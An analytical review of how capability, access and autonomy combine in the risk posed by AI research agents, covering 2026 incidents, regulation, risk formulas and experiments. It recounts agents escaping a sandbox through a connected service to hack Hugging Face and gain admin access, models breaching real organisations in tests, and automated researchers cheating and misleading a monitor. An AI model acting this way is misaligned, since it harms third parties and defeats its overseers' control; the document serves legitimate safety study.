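METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because more evidence had appeared since Anthropic released the model. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it doing so. The conclusion was probably right, but some of the best support for it came after the model was in use, which is a problem for anyone who wants to judge capability before granting access. The lack of public reports is also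 weak evidence about work inside a company, which outsiders rarely see.

The judgement became harder during the year. By Anthropic's August report, its best task-based tests had saturated, and the company kept its "low" rating for automated research with noticeably less conviction, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is. The public report put the acceleration of progress at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version, as Zinner recounts, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The 1.5% gap between 1.97 and two is surely smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

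On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reported the same decision. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold can apply to the company's rate of progress as well as to a single model.

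Anthropic has good reason to act on a forecast, because it admitted in the same filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast, since Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them. Its planned response is mostly supervision. It intends to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems.

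### Laws that select models by training compute

Lawmakers have largely avoided these difficulties by treating training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for capability. A developer can estimate it before training the model. Unlike discretionary compute, it would be the same for the kernel task and the training week.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

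SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. The law doesn't limit what an internal agent may access or do without approval.

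The AI Act is less clear. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, exempt a company's own model from the duties when it is used only for internal processes, but also say that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. A separate article excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Arguably, a research model that a company never releases could fall outside most of the rules.

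In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework to show how it complies with both sets of rules, and said that some of its internal practices go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a compliance framework too, but the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment (reported by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter rules that would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and would let regulators block either step. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also delayed training its own next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Delaying training makes most sense if capability is a large part of the risk,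 since a company that fully trusted its access limits could train the model first and contain it.

### What happened to the limits in 2026

Capable models have widened their own access in at least one real case. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models, mainly an unreleased research model, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to have no internet access, and those assigned to work alone were not supposed to communicate. But they could reach a shared internal service that was connected to the internet, and they used it to get online and exchange messages.

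Starting on 10 July, the agents gained access to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

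This is strong evidence that a stated limit may not hold in practice. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got past it by using flaws nobody had known about. No employee decided to give them more access. A less capable model would probably have stayed inside the same sandbox.

But it doesn't show that limits are useless against such a model, because several protections were missing or failed for ordinary reasons. OpenAI had not run its monitors on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents on the internet in late May, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, since the company improved its monitors knowing what the agents had done.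 Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they could not fill in the earlier history.

OpenAI's later experiments are also evidence that capability alone does not explain the risk. In the company's test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and instructions of the public ChatGPT product, although its underlying ability was unchanged. The figure is OpenAI's own, and the word "could" suggests that the fall was smaller in some cases. In the incident, some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to take part. OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

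Anthropic's incidents depended more clearly on access. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reported that code from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The tests were meant to stay within a practice environment, but faulty configuration let the models reach real systems.

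According to Calvin's account in thezvi, Anthropic told Congress that the cause was this misconfiguration and not misaligned goals, but later walked back that claim. Even if their goals were partly at fault, the models did not have to defeat a working barrier to reach the outside world, so the case is weaker evidence than OpenAI's that capable models obtain their own access.

The British AI Security Institute counted the runs where nothing went wrong, which incident reports usually leave out. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, so about 8% of runs had at least one. At that rate, a company that starts thousands of runs a day would have many runs with violations. The count alone doesn't separate agents that got past a control from agents that used access nobody had closed off, and only the first kind would support the argument about self-acquired access.

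People who put more weight on access reply that misconfiguration supports their view. The Anthropic models could not have breached organisations they couldn't reach, and the OpenAI agents got out through a service that someone had left connected. This reply seems right, but capability is still part of the explanation. Many badly configured systems go unnoticed for years because nobody able to exploit them comes across them. As models get better at finding such mistakes, a company has to make fewer of them to stay equally safe.

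The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents also happened during tests of hacking skill, in which the agents were assigned to attack software. They may be weak evidence of how often an agent choosing training data would do the same, but they are better evidence of what could happen if one tried. Even in the kernel task, the single chip confines the agent only if the machine has no connection to other systems or the model lacks the skill to use one.

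## The view that delegated autonomy is itself the hazard

Other researchers worry most about the decision to let an AI act alone. On their view, the company in the running example took its biggest risk when it stopped approving runs and let the agent work unsupervised for a week, and the same model would have been much safer as an adviser. They disagree about what a company should withhold from an AI. Some would not let it run its own code, some would build it without goals, and some would accept very capable systems as long as every job has limits.

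### Control ceded, level by level

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into a year later. They define an AI agent as software that can make plans suited to its context in an environment it can't fully predict, and sort systems into five levels of autonomy.

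| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which prepared function to use, and with what inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
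| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

The top level differs most clearly from the others in security. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can block contact with outsiders. A fully autonomous agent can write the code for that contact itself.

The agent in the training week looks fully autonomous. The kernel agent writes new code but can't run it until the engineer approves, so it is probably a level lower. But Mitchell and colleagues also describe full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and a chip budget or a restricted login might count as such a constraint. In that case, even the agent in the training week may not be fully autonomous. If such limits don't count, nearly every unsupervised AI research agent is fully autonomous, because these agents work by writing and running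 code, and the proposed ban would cover most automated research.

To support their claim about risk, Mitchell and colleagues collected definitions of agents, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and used them to list fourteen values, such as privacy and efficiency. They judged how more autonomy would affect each. They concluded that risk rises with autonomy for safety, security, privacy and flexibility. They expected both more risk and more benefit for assistiveness, efficiency and relevance.

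For several other values, including accuracy and truthfulness, they traced the risk to the underlying model and argued that autonomy amplifies it. An inaccurate model that can call tools may pick the wrong one, and in a multi-step agent, one error can cause another. They made a similar argument about safety, that individually harmless steps may combine into something harmful that no guardrail was written to stop.

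These mechanisms are plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not measure harm from agents at different levels of autonomy, so their ratings indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. They also conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit, although they expect some benefits to grow with autonomy. Both claims can be true only if partly autonomous systems provide nearly all of the benefit.

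"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" ends with a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by checking other systems. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge of launching missiles, but a weaker reason to have one approve every ten-minute experiment on a small model.

### Prediction without goals

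In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue for removing agency, which they describe as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. Their reason is that nobody knows how to set an AI's goals in a way that rules out unwanted behaviour.

If a developer states a goal loosely, the system may satisfy the wording but not the intent. In the training week, an agent told to raise a score for following instructions might find a mixture that only teaches small models the quirks of the scoring script. Even if the goal is stated perfectly, the model may learn a different one that produces the same behaviour during training and testing. In both cases, Bengio and colleagues expect a capable agent to find that staying in operation and gaining power help it achieve its goal, whatever that is.

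They worry most about agency combined with superhuman ability, and don't claim that agency is equally dangerous in every system. They accept that developers can also reduce the danger by limiting an AI's knowledge, the scope of its actions or how far ahead it can plan. They can't say how likely a catastrophe is, but they argue that the possible harm is severe enough to justify precaution.

Their alternative, Scientist AI, would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Developers would train it to explain what people say and do, whereas current language models learn to imitate people.

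Bengio and colleagues also want to prevent an AI from developing goals by accident. One danger is that its predictions can influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. The researchers would therefore train the AI with an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world, and ask it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect.

Scientist AI could still help with research. Suppose a researcher wants to know which data mixture is best. The system could propose several theories of why some mixtures work and estimate how probable each one is. The researcher could then choose and launch the experiment that would best distinguish between the theories. Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes goal-seeking agents unnecessary for designing experiments. But people would still have to run the experiments, which is much of the work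 the company wanted to hand over.

They also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high. They expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more compute should bring the system closer to it. All of this is a research plan, so the evidence for it is theoretical.

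### Capable services with limits

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions picturing very capable AI as a single mind that pursues its own aims. It proposes thinking of it instead as a collection of services that perform tasks for people. Developers could still build agents, but in a passage quoted on the EA Forum, a discussion site, Drexler denies that agents are "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

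The wiki of LessWrong, another discussion site, defines a service in Drexler's sense as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would qualify, even though it would need to know a great deal about the world, but a system that pursues open-ended goals with no time limit would not.

Both jobs in the running example fit this definition. The training week, for instance, has one question, a fixed budget and an end date. Drexler's approach therefore limits run length and compute more than it limits autonomy. An agent could make every decision within those limits, so a company could follow his advice and still build what Mitchell and colleagues want to ban.

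A definition that only requires some limit doesn't specify how large the limit should be. A seven-day run is bounded whether it uses one chip or the whole cluster. The company could also start a new training week every Monday and give the agent its notes from the week before, so the project would continue indefinitely even though each job ended on time.

Part of Drexler's picture has also become harder to apply, because companies now build general models and use each one for many services. Few services are kept safe by a model that can do only one thing, so companies have to limit what a service does through how they set up the job.

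### A harmless script and a wrapped predictor

Autonomy alone does not determine risk. A backup script can copy files every night for ten years without anyone watching or approving anything, yet it is less dangerous than the agent in the training week.

Mitchell and colleagues can reply that the script isn't an agent by their definition, because it follows fixed instructions and makes no plans. That reply doesn't cover a small language model that solves sudoku puzzles by writing and running code on an isolated computer. The model plans and runs new code, so it belongs at their top level, yet it is hardly more dangerous than the script. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, which allows for such systems.

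A more defensible reply is that more autonomy makes any given system riskier. The sudoku solver, for example, would be a little safer if it couldn't run code. But this claim no longer supports a general ban, because the added risk may be tiny. It also fits Mitchell and colleagues' own account of accuracy, in which autonomy amplifies a fault the model already has, so autonomy adds little risk if the fault can do almost no damage.

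A different objection to Scientist AI is that an engineer could put it in a scaffold that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to raise a model's score and then carries out that action. The whole system would behave like an agent, even though Scientist AI itself had no goal.

Supporters of Scientist AI can reply that the goal would then be in a program people can read, and that the predictor would have no aims of its own to hide. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that a second copy of Scientist AI could withhold answers likely to cause harm. These are advantages over an agent with hidden goals, but they don't help much if the engineer states the goal badly. The most probable way to raise a score may be to tamper with the scoring script, and an honest predictor would give that as its answer.

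The second copy might catch this, but an engineer who can add the loop may also be able to remove that check. Bengio and colleagues accept that some people may deliberately deploy dangerous agents. A company that builds a model without goals therefore still has to control what people connect to it.

### What autonomy buys in alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence of what would be lost by withholding autonomy from AI research agents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training.

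Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any score. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

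The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them got no credit for the others. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

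The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), and was 82% for deception. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

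Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably benefited from luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. A fairer test would also give the researchers two days to run experiments.

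A second comparison is more useful for deciding what to delegate. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups of runs performed about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents may not need human guidance, but the result also implies that a company could choose the starting idea without losing performance. The agents' advantage probably came from trying many methods without waiting for a person.

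The agents had that freedom only within narrow limits on time, chips and permitted methods. They were fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' table, but they also fit Drexler's idea of a service. At least for this kind of research, a company can get much of the benefit of autonomy without giving an agent a large budget or an open-ended assignment.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by chance, while a few tried to mislead the monitor about a banned plan. None of the methods reported as best came from cheating. The true rate could be higher because the count includes only cheating that the monitors caught, though Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

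In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model had closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for alignment, although the test covered only the ten chosen failures. The test also let an agent influence the training of a stronger model, and a misaligned agent would need that access to pass on its aims.

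A program could score all these tasks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people on another well-specified problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Much alignment research can't be scored this way, and Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that reviewers of such research may miss systematic errors. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, giving agents more autonomy in both fields could widen the gap.

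### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on capability research. After eleven weeks of studying internal data and interviewing employees, METR's staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

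METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that people remained in control, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI could not make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

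How much acceleration a company loses by withholding autonomy therefore depends heavily on which kinds of autonomy it withholds. Anthropic would probably have kept most of the acceleration if it had banned only research without human direction, but it could have lost much of it by banning every agent that writes and runs its own code.

METR's estimate has serious limits. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known website, reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all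 developers.

Anthropic staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, much as it had Anthropic's earlier staff survey.

METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the material METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both concerns are reasonable, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence and have to rely on METR's judgement. Infobae reports that METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret some of the data.

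Agents can also speed up research without yet being dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR found no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. If agents begin to make important contributions alone, companies will give up more by keeping people in charge of research than they did in 2026.

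## The view that capability and access multiply each other

"Access" here means the affordances an agent can use and its permissions to use them. Some researchers conclude that serious harm needs several conditions at once, so the danger from one depends on how much there is of the others. For example, a very able model on an isolated chip has few means of causing harm, while a backup script that can reach every file in a company can't plan how to use them. On their view, moving from the kernel task to the training week adds little risk with a weak model and a lot with a strong one.

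### Conditions that must all hold

Sharkey and colleagues laid the basis for this view with their causal framework in 2024. They start from the effects an AI system has on the world and work backwards to its behaviour, then to the capabilities, propensities and affordances behind that behaviour. An auditor can try to break this chain at any link. The framework has no rule for combining the links into a single figure.

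Stix and colleagues divide similar factors into those intrinsic to the model (capability and propensity) and those extrinsic to it (deployment context, affordances and permissions). They give advice only on the extrinsic factors because they think researchers understand too little about how the intrinsic ones contribute to loss of control.

That choice makes most sense if the factors multiply. A company that can't tell how likely its model is to misbehave can still halve the risk by halving what the model can reach. If the factors added instead, limiting access wouldn't reduce the share of the risk that comes from the model itself.

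Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them without help. Control is not lost until misalignment or an ordinary malfunction triggers it. They expect society to reach this state because companies and governments have strong incentives to give better systems more important work. They don't estimate how likely any particular disaster is.

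Several other groups use similar lists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, point to how critical the setting is and what access and permissions the system has. In May 2026, METR used means, motive and opportunity, which correspond roughly to capability, propensity and access. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists affordances alongside capabilities and propensities as sources of systemic risk, but the list doesn't establish whether these sources add or multiply.

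*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives the plainest statement that all the conditions must hold. The UN General Assembly set up the panel, which has 40 experts. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs it, named three conditions that could together cause people to lose control of an AI: its goal conflicts with what they want, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. He said that all three had come together that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

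The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had studied the break-in for its first brief. The brief's web summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, adds that greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide what it does. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a more precise claim from the brief. When a system fails because it lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, more competence often helps. But when it consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, better planning can make the unwanted behaviour worse. More capability can therefore reduce or increase risk, depending on the system's propensity.

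In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) see the break-in as a company's failure of oversight and object that the panel treats it mainly as a failure of the model's alignment. They worry that the panel's framing makes corporate misconduct look like a technical problem and draws attention away from legal liability, which lawmakers already know how to use.

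If the conditions really multiply, nobody can say how much each one contributed to the break-in, just as nobody can say what share of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Either better oversight or better goals might have prevented it. It is more practical to ask which condition people can reduce most easily and reliably, and Tucker and colleagues have a good case for starting with the company. The disagreement is also narrower than their title suggests, because the panel called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson in its press release.

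### A sum and a product

The simplest additive formula for risk is

R = C + A

where R is the risk, C is capability and A is access. A multiplicative formula based on the conditions above is

R = P × C × A × L

- **P, propensity**, is the chance that the agent attempts a harmful act its operator did not authorise.
- **A, access**, is the chance that an agent making such an attempt can reach what it needs.
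- **C, capability**, is the chance that it succeeds, given the attempt and the access.
- **L, severity**, is the size of the loss if it succeeds.

The factors are multiplied because the chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. P × A × C is therefore exactly the chance of harm, as long as each factor is measured under the conditions in the list. Multiplying that chance by L gives the expected loss.

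This derivation doesn't require the factors to be independent. But people who use the formula usually want to make the stronger claim that a company can change one factor without changing the others. That claim does require independence, and it can be false.

Harm requires both capability and access, so adding the two overstates the risk when one is missing. A capable model in cold storage does nothing, and neither does a program that has a login but no ability to use it, yet a plain sum gives both a substantial risk. A sum fits cases where each factor can cause harm without the other. If two independent events have chances a and b, the chance that at least one happens is a + b − ab, which is close to a + b when both are small.

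An example with invented numbers shows how the formulas differ. A weak model has a capability of 0.1 and a strong one 0.4. Access is 0.05 in the kernel task and 0.5 in the training week. Propensity and severity are both 1, so they don't affect the results.

| Formula and model | Kernel task | Training week | Added by wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, weak model | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Product, strong model | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
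| Sum, weak model | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Sum, strong model | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Only the pattern within each formula matters, because the sum isn't a probability and would exceed 1 for a capability of 0.7 in the training week. Wider access adds the same amount under the sum whichever model the company uses, but under the product it adds four times as much risk with the strong model as with the weak one.

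Measured as a ratio, however, wider access has the same effect on both models under the product, since it makes each ten times as risky. Whether two factors "interact" therefore depends on whether one counts differences or ratios. Taking logarithms even turns the product into a sum:

log R = log P + log C + log A + log L

For a company deciding what to allow, absolute differences in risk are a better guide than ratios, because 18 extra disasters per 100 jobs are worse than 4.5 extra, even if both are tenfold increases.

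If risk is the product of capability and access, upgrading the model raises the risk even when nobody changes a permission. If the company replaces the weak model with the strong one during a series of training weeks, the risk rises from 0.05 to 0.2. To keep it at 0.05, the company would have to cut access from 0.5 to 0.125. An access review done before the upgrade would therefore be out of date.

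Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the four factors could be three times too low, the product could be 81 times too low. Propensity is an especially difficult factor because it is hard to measure and a company would like it to be tiny. A company that estimates it near zero can justify almost any access, but if the true propensity is ten times the estimate, the risk is also ten times what the company calculated.

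A more basic objection is that access can replace capability. A strong model without an administrator's password might get in through a flaw in the cluster's software, but a weak model with the password could delete a shared data set with a single command. For that kind of harm, C is close to 1 for both models once they have access, so wider access might add as much risk for the weak model as for the strong one. It could add more for the weak model if the strong one would have got in anyway.

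So multiplying capability by access, with a large gap in capability, is most convincing for harms that stay difficult after the agent has access, such as poisoning a data set so subtly that the change survives review. A single number for a model's capability can't cover both this and the deletion, so the calculation should have a separate C for each kind of harm.

### When a model widens its own access

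The formula so far treats access as something the company sets. A capable model may get more, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face. One simple way to include this is to replace A with

A′ = A + (1 − A) × g

where g is the chance that the model obtains the missing access for itself. The first part is what the company gave it. The second is what the company held back, multiplied by the chance that the model gets it anyway.

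Suppose g is 0 for the weak model and 0.2 for the strong one. The weak model's figures stay the same. The strong model's effective access in the kernel task rises from 0.05 to 0.24, and its risk from 0.02 to 0.096. In the training week its effective access is 0.6 and its risk is 0.24. Wider access now adds 0.144 to the strong model's risk, compared with 0.18 before.

Raising g makes the strong model more dangerous in both jobs, but it makes the choice between the jobs matter less. Keeping the model in the kernel task cuts its risk by a factor of ten when g is 0, but only by a factor of 2.5 when g is 0.2. If g were 1, the strong model would have a risk of 0.4 in either job, because access would drop out of the formula.

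Yudkowsky and Soares argue for that extreme in the case of superhuman systems. Their view and the multiplicative one can therefore be written as the same formula with different values of g. A company that expects its containment to hold will set g near 0 and focus on access, while someone who expects a superhuman opponent will set it near 1.

The value of g depends on both the model and the barrier. An undiscovered flaw or a service left connected raises it, and repairs lower it. People can also raise it. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them extra affordances or permissions. A company could estimate g by having a model try to get past a barrier in a contained test, but the estimate would hold only for similar barriers.

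Access can also increase capability, since an agent with enough compute may train or run other models to help it. Capability and access then depend on each other. The chain of conditional probabilities is still valid, but a table that changes one factor at a time no longer predicts the effect of changing access.

### Wrong results that people trust

All versions of the product give a risk of zero when access is zero, yet an agent that only summarises safety tests can still do harm if somebody believes a false summary. This harm needs its own term:

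R = P × C × A × L + W × T × M

W is the chance that the agent's result is wrong, T is the chance that people act on it without catching the error, and M is the loss if they do. The two parts are added because they are separate routes to harm. The formula would have to be more complicated for an agent that uses both routes at once, such as one that alters a run and then lies about it.

Suppose W is 0.05, T is 0.5 and M is 1, so the extra term is 0.025. In the kernel task, that is more than the strong model's risk of 0.02 before counting any access it acquires for itself, so restricting its access further would barely reduce the larger part of the risk. In the training week the product is 0.2, so the extra term matters less, although T would probably be higher because the result is harder to check.

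Capability can raise or lower this term. A better model makes fewer honest mistakes, which lowers W. But people may check a reliable model less often, which raises T. More skill also raises T if a misaligned model uses it to hide its errors from reviewers. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between a model with good aims and one with bad ones, as the passage from the UN panel's brief implies.

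### Scores already in use

Published scores for AI agents mix sums and products, usually with little evidence for the exact form. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose this one for AI agents in financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The letters have new meanings here. I is impact, the greatest harm a wrong output could do, rated from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, rated from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. T is the sum of points for the agent's tools, up to a maximum of 20, with points ranging from 0.5 for a tool that reads internal data to 5 for one that makes irreversible changes, such as executing a trade. The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in the top tier, those that score from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in the middle tier, and the rest are in the bottom tier.

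Narayanan and Nagaraj arrived at the cap and the weights by examining how a simpler formula fails. If tool points are uncapped and added directly to the product of impact and autonomy, an agent with many harmless tools can get a high score. In their example, an agent that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools scores 32, while an agent that appraises collateral scores 29. Under the revised formula, the indexing agent scores 9.2 and the collateral agent 15.8, which puts them in different tiers.

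This is a good argument against an unlimited sum, but it doesn't show that the replacement is right, since many other caps and weights would also put those two agents in a sensible order. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the weights as design settings and demonstrated the scheme on 17 simulated agents. They had no record of real harm to compare the scores with.

The choices still have large effects. If a person approves every action, an agent can score at most 14, which puts it in the bottom tier even if it can make irreversible trades of any size. The formula thus assumes that approval works extremely well. It also has no term for the model's capability or propensity, so swapping in a much stronger model would not change the score. A company using the formula for research agents would detect the added risk of moving from the kernel task to the training week, but not any added risk from upgrading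 the model.

Narayanan and Nagaraj block every agent that depends, directly or through others, on one that failed. They don't base this decision, their most drastic, on their severity score, which adds 15 points for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one. These weights are arbitrary, and a threshold of 15 points would treat three blocked agents as equal to one failure only because of them. For research agents, blocking by dependency may be the better approach to a problem like a corrupted data set, where the main question is which agents used it.

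*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) uses a mostly additive formula to choose how much autonomy a coding agent should get. The formula takes the expected value of a plan and subtracts weighted amounts for its cost, its expected loss from failure and the human attention it needs. Adding these terms is easy to justify because a company has to pay for the computing, the failures and the reviewers' time. One term still contains a product, since expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by its size. Bhati describes the weights as organisational policy, as are most weights in formulas of this kind.

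### Tencent's factorial experiment

The most direct experimental evidence on how such factors combine comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, ran AI agents through ordinary office and engineering tasks in a simulated environment. Each task had a permitted way to finish, even if that sometimes meant reporting that the agent was stuck. They varied three factors independently:

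- **Goal pressure.** Some agents had an urgent deadline or a strict performance target, and others did not.
- **Visible limits.** Some agents kept their full instructions in view. For others, the scaffold replaced the earlier conversation with a summary that kept the goal but left out the prohibitions. Scaffolds often summarise in this way when a job outgrows the amount of text a model can handle.
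- **An unsafe action.** In some runs, a tool that could break the rules became available partway through the task. In others it never appeared.

These factors give eight combinations. Five models each ran five times under every combination in each of six kinds of task, for a total of 1,200 runs. Follow-up tests brought the total to 1,800. A program recorded a "loss of control" whenever an agent made an unauthorised change to something outside itself and nothing stopped the change. Considering a forbidden action, or trying one that the system blocked, didn't count.

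| Limits in the agent's view | Unsafe action available | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | No | 0% |
| Dropped | No | 0% |
| Visible | Yes | 9.33% |
| Dropped | Yes | 55% |

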